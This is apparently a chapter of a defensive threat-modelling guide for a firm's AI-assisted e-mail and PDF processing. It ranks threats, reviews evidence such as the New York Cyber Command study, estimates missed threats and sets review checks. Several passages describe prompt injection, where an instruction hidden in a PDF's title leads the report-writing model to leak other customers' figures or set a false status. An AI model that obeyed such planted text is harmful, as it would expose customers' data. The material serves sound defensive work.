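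### Ranking three threats to the e-mail system

The firm still has to decide which threats to work on first. It can compare them by the access an attacker needs, what the attacker would gain, how easy the attack has proved in tests and how much harm it would do. Labelling each entry "evidence" or "judgement" helps the team see which parts of the ranking new information could change.

| | Stolen staff password | Hidden instruction that leaks customers' figures | False sales figures in a PDF |
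|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Evidence: one password, plus the second login step if there is one | Evidence: the firm's e-mail address | Evidence: the firm's e-mail address |
| Attacker's gain | Judgement: high, because the records are easy to sell or use for blackmail | Judgement: high for a customer's competitor, lower for others | Judgement: low for most attackers |
| Ease | Evidence: attackers often choose this method | Evidence: a similar attack worked on Microsoft's assistant. The firm has not tested its own system | None that applies. Most poisoning research alters training data, and the firm trains no model |
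| Harm | Judgement: every customer's figures could leak | Judgement: the same if the report-writing model can search all records, otherwise one spoiled report | Judgement: wrong reports that nobody notices for months |

Based on this information, the stolen password ranks first, the hidden instruction second and the false figures third. The password ranks first because attackers are known to use stolen passwords and the harm doesn't depend on anything still unknown about the system. If the report-writing model can open only one customer's record at a time, the hidden instruction may rank below the false figures, which are harder to notice.

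Giving each cell a score from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores would produce a result that looks more exact than the information behind it. A product owner who sees a score of 60 beside a score of 48 can't tell that both depend on a guess about the attacker's motives.

The firm can replace some of the judgements with quick checks. Checking the model's permissions should take a few minutes, and sending 20 test PDFs with hidden instructions through a copy of the system would take perhaps an afternoon. The calculation for quiet months also applies to the PDF tests. If all 20 attacks fail, the attack could still succeed up to about 3 times in 20, or 15%. At that rate, an attacker who can send a new PDF every day would soon succeed, so the firm should limit what the model can open even if every test attack fails.

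## Judging whether the threat model was good enough

Once the e-mail firm has ranked its threats and agreed on mitigations, it has to decide whether the analysis is finished. The organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied generally had no strict criteria for this. Their sessions usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or when the group had covered every element on the diagram. Running out of ideas is a poor reason to stop when the team is new to AI, because people who have never heard of threats such as prompt injection will stop before considering them.

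Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that there is still no agreed benchmark for a threat model. A team can, however, measure four things, though a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

| What the team measures | How the e-mail firm could do it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the document | Check that it has a current diagram, a full list and clear wording | Whether the list contains the threats that matter |
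| Threats found | Compare the list with one that somebody else made independently | Whether anyone acts on the list |
| Mitigations made | Count the agreed changes that are in use and pass a test | Whether they prevented any attack |
| Harm avoided | Compare the firm's losses with what they would have been otherwise | Very little, but the firm can't observe what would have happened |

Document quality is the easiest to measure, because a reviewer can check it in ten minutes without understanding the system. For the same reason, it is the weakest evidence of security. A neat document that covers all 166 pairs of element and threat could still miss the route through the PDF's title, while a photograph of a whiteboard that shows this route could lead to a repair the same week. Participants in the Dutch interviews also thought the process mattered more than the quality of the document. Many of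 them wanted the sessions to make developers more alert to security, which none of the four measures captures.

Counting the threats found is more informative, but nobody has a complete list to compare them with. *The Danger Within* (2024), which proposes a method for modelling insider threats, acknowledges that an evaluation can't show that analysts have found every threat, since some may be unknown. An expert's list is an imperfect substitute because experts miss threats too. Adamov and colleagues avoided this problem by using applications with known flaws, but a firm doesn't have a list of known flaws for its own system.

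Mitigations are easy to count, but the total can mislead. Ten small changes to the model's instructions would add more to the total than removing one permission, even if that permission is what makes a leak possible.

A firm cares most about how much harm its threat model prevented, but this can rarely be shown. Suppose similar firms each suffer an average of one successful attack every ten years, and threat modelling halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow about 470 firms with threat models and 470 without for a year. The firms would also have to notice every successful attack, and the two groups would have to be equally careful in other ways.

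Without such a study, people rely on individual cases. Dutch participants said that threat modelling during the purchase of a system later prevented a specific ransomware attack. That may be true, but the published account doesn't explain how they knew. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) expresses only moderate confidence that threat modelling usefully structures risk, partly because few threat models have been checked against real incidents.

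### What happened at New York City Cyber Command

The best field evidence on outcomes comes from the organisation that defends New York City's government against cyber attacks. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of its 67 employees, then checked what had changed after 30 and 120 days (*The Battle for New York*, 2018). Eighteen of the 25 were technicians, and the others worked in leadership and support. The 25 had an average of almost 15 years of experience in IT and security, but none had applied a threat modelling method before.

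Each participant took a one-hour class on Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, and then spent up to an hour applying it to their own job. Participants named their objective and identified the one asset that everything else depended on. They worked out what that asset needed to function, how it could fail and what an attacker would need to make it fail. They then wrote a defence plan. Applying the method took about 37 minutes on average.

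The 25 plans contained 147 mitigations. The participants judged that 33% of these were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already sufficiently in place. Two of the organisation's leaders reviewed the plans and thought that 24 of the 25 would address the threats, although they rated 8 of these only "somewhat likely" to do so. They considered 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately.

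After 30 days, 21 participants had carried out at least one of their mitigations, and 20 used ideas from threat modelling in their routine work. Four of the other five said they were too busy. After 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight new types of control, and the researchers measured the effects of three.

| New control | Result within 120 days | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
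| A second login step for 80 accounts | It stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special permissions | What the attackers would have done with the accounts |
| Monitoring software on 1,331 more devices | It detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical | How many would have succeeded |
| A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws | 17 researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which the organisation then fixed | Whether an attacker would have found them |

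The result for the login step is the most convincing, because an attacker who gets that far normally already has the password. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret. The paper's summary describes them as blocked, but the detailed results describe attempts that the new software identified and staff then verified and dealt with. The organisation's lead engineer for this software believed all of them could have led to successful attacks or outages. Some may have been attempts to reinfect devices that attackers had compromised before the software was installed.

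Stevens and colleagues make a good case that the new controls caused these results, because the organisation added them where there had been none. It is less clear that threat modelling was necessary. The study had no comparison group, and a second login step is such common advice that an ordinary security review might also have recommended it. Stevens and colleagues reply that the organisation already followed the applicable standards and still lacked these measures, but this shows only that following the standards wasn't enough. The participants were also volunteers, and the leaders who judged the plans worked for the same organisation.

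### What carries over to AI systems

The training format would probably work for the e-mail firm too. The firm could spare an hour for teaching and an hour for practice, and 24 of the 25 participants in New York said, unprompted, that the individual session helped them understand the method better than the class alone. The second login step would also protect the firm's accounts in the same way.

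However, the New York staff mostly dealt with weaknesses that experienced IT workers recognise, such as outdated permissions and untested backup sites. The firm's developers had no similar experience to help them find a route for prompt injection, so after two hours of training they might produce a good plan for protecting passwords but overlook the PDF's title.

The results would be harder to measure too. If the firm's software rejects an unexpected status value, the firm may not be able to tell from the log whether a hidden instruction or an ordinary model error produced that value. If the supplier replaced the model during the 120 days, the firm would also struggle to separate the effect of its mitigations from that of the new model.

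No comparable study of an AI system appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Adamov and colleagues came closest when they tested two threat modelling tools, but they measured only the threats found. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recorded threats and developers' first impressions, but not what the firm did afterwards. Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to study several products at an industrial partner once their drafting tool is in use there, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

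### Estimating how many threats are missing

A team can estimate how many threats it has missed using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them and release them. If half of a second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

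For a threat model, two people analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. Suppose one analyst finds 12 threats and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second analyst found 6 of the first analyst's 12 threats, or half. If that person is equally good at finding the rest, their 10 threats are also about half of the total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the analysts found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different threats, so about four are missing. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a version corrected for small numbers. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19 threats in total.

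The estimate depends heavily on which threats count as the same. One analyst might write "hidden text changes the status" and the other "a PDF makes the model misbehave", and somebody has to decide whether these match. The table shows how much such decisions change the estimate when the lists are kept at 12 and 10 threats.

| Threats in common | Different threats found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
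|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The method is therefore better for deciding whether to look again than for reporting an exact number. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated code inspections by two people and found that the corrected estimate led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting anything twice. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from real inspections of requirements documents and found that the estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Both studies concern software defects, which may be easier to match than threats.

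Shared blind spots are the main reason to expect too low an estimate. Suppose the system has ten more threats that all work through the model, and neither analyst knows such attacks exist. The analysts would still find 12 and 10 threats, with 6 in common, and the formula would still give 20. The real total would be 30, so they would have missed 14 threats instead of 4. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a related calculation has the same limitation, because it covers only what the same search process could still find.

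The estimate can be too low even if the analysts have a small chance of finding the hard threats. Imagine 10 easy threats that each analyst finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each analyst would find 11 threats, with about 8 in common. The formula would give a total of about 15, half the real number, and the analysts would wrongly conclude from their agreement that the list was nearly complete.

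If the analysts divide the work, the estimate can instead be too high, because they find few of the same threats. This happens when a security engineer looks only at passwords and a developer looks only at the model. Both should analyse the same part of the system without talking to each other. Two drafts from the same AI tool are a poor substitute for two analysts, because the same gaps in the tool's knowledge can affect both drafts.

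It would take less work to ask the analysts how many threats they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the typical inspector's estimate was accurate. But the students who tested STRIDE found only about a third of the threats and seemed unaware of it, so a confident answer from a team new to AI is weak evidence that they found most of the threats.

### Comparing the list with a red team's findings

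A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission, and may know attacks that the analysts don't. Suppose a red team succeeds with five attacks on a test copy of the e-mail system, and three of them are on the firm's list. The list covers 60% of these attacks, but with only five findings, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 15% to 95% of the attacks such a team could find.

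The firm can learn more from the two missing attacks than from the percentage. If one used a connection that isn't on the diagram, the firm should correct the diagram. If the analysts didn't know that type of attack, they need help from an expert. If they discussed the attack but dismissed it as unlikely, they should check what else they dismissed for the same reason.

This comparison works only if the red team hasn't seen the list. Participants in the Dutch study liked to use threat models to plan penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) because this saved the testers effort. But testers who start from the team's list are less likely to find what it's missing. The firm could withhold the list on the first day and share it on the second. Even then, a short test will probably miss attacks that develop slowly, such as false figures that accumulate in customers' records over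 months.

### Making sure that somebody acts on the results

Each mitigation the firm accepts needs an owner, a deadline and a ticket that another person could act on. In New York, the leaders considered 9 of the 25 plans too vague to carry out immediately. One security analyst had written "Better change control. Better roll back procedures." Most of the Dutch participants also said threat modelling results were hard to interpret, so a ticket should include a way to check that the change works.

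The table shows how the e-mail firm might record three decisions.

| Threat | Decision | Owner and date | Check or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a PDF's title reaches the report-writing model | Replace the title with a number that the system generates | Developer of the PDF processing, in two weeks | Send a PDF with an instruction as its title. The customer's record should contain only the number |
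| The report-writing model can search every customer's records | Limit each request to one customer | Administrator of the Azure account, in one week | Use the model's account to request another customer's record. The system should refuse |
| A hidden sentence causes a false "valid" status | Accept the risk | Product owner, review in six months | Correcting the error takes five hours, and no later step relies on the status |

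Without a recorded reason, nobody can tell later whether the firm accepted a risk deliberately or forgot about it. The recorded reason also helps people see when the decision is out of date. If a developer starts using the status to let documents through automatically, the last row of the table no longer holds and the product owner has to decide again.

The firm should open tickets only for agreed mitigations, not for every threat, which keeps the number manageable. One Dutch participant worried that a threat modelling tool would automatically create ten thousand tickets.

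Six participants in New York turned a wall of their main meeting room into an "urgent priorities" board a week after their individual sessions. They used it to plan two weeks of work at a time and to show senior leaders their progress. The leaders later moved the board into project management software and added demonstrations of finished defences. A small firm could get most of the benefit by adding a column to the board its developers already use.

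Management also needs a regular report, which about half of the organisations in the community survey did not provide. One page every three months should be enough for the e-mail firm. It could list the serious threats without a working mitigation, the overdue tickets, the accepted risks and any decision that needs money or authority. It should leave out the total number of threats found, because that number rises when the team looks harder and a manager could mistake the rise for worse security.

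The report should also cover the defences that worked. Verreydt and colleagues observe that a penetration test with no findings often produces a very short report, which can leave people feeling they wasted their time. If the testers tried the hidden sentence and the firm's restrictions stopped it, the developers and their manager should hear about it.

### Signs of a threat model that exists only on paper

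Some threat models meet a requirement without changing the system. Several signs are easy to check:

- Every threat would fit any other company's software, and none mentions PDFs, customers' figures or the supplier.
- The developers can't name anything they changed because of the analysis.
- All the mitigations existed before the first session. Some overlap is normal, as in New York, but a complete match suggests that the team only described its current defences.
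- The owner of every ticket is "the team" or somebody who has left the firm.
- Nobody has edited the document since the launch, although the supplier has replaced the model.
- There are no accepted risks. The firm may have fixed everything, but it is more likely that nobody made the difficult decisions.

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. For example, a team that analyses a simple internal tool might find that its existing defences are enough. Several signs together are a good reason to test the threat model before relying on it.

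### A short test for accepting or returning a threat model

The reviewer should be someone who didn't take part in the analysis, such as a developer from another project or the expert the firm hired for its first session. The test below should take about half an hour with the system's developers present. It is a suggestion, and nobody has measured how well it separates good threat models from bad ones. The findings are invented examples from a first version of the e-mail firm's threat model, written before the team discovered the route through the title.

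| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one output of an AI-assisted process and ask where it goes | The PDF's title goes into a customer's record, but the diagram has no arrow for this | Return |
| Follow a hidden instruction to the worst harm it could cause | The analysis stops at a false "valid" status | Return |
| Look for threats from the supplier, unchecked outputs and excessive access | The list covers the supplier and access, but not unchecked outputs | Return |
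| Try one mitigation | The account that processes PDFs can't open customer records, as agreed | Pass |
| Open three tickets | Each has an owner and a deadline, but one is a week late | Correct |
| Read the accepted risks | One has no recorded reason | Correct |
| Ask who has looked for missing threats independently | Nobody has | Correct |

The third check covers areas that the three AI-oriented methods missed. The team doesn't have to find a threat in each area, but if it finds none, it should be able to explain why.

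"Return" means the analysis has a gap that could hide a serious threat, or a tested mitigation doesn't work. "Correct" means the reviewer can accept the threat model once somebody has agreed to fix the problem by a certain date. This distinction keeps reviewers from delaying a sound analysis over a late ticket, or accepting an analysis that misses a threat just because its tickets are in order.

Here the reviewer returns the threat model, but the team doesn't have to start again because all three serious failures come from the same missing arrow. The developers can draw it, answer three more STRIDE questions about the new data flow, and then follow the title to the report-writing model. This should take less than an hour, and it reveals the possible leak of other customers' figures.

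When the team submits the new version, the reviewer should ask the developers to trace a different output, such as the processed e-mail data, because they will have prepared an answer about the title. If they can, and the leak now has a mitigation with an owner and a deadline, the reviewer can accept the threat model until the next change that requires a review.
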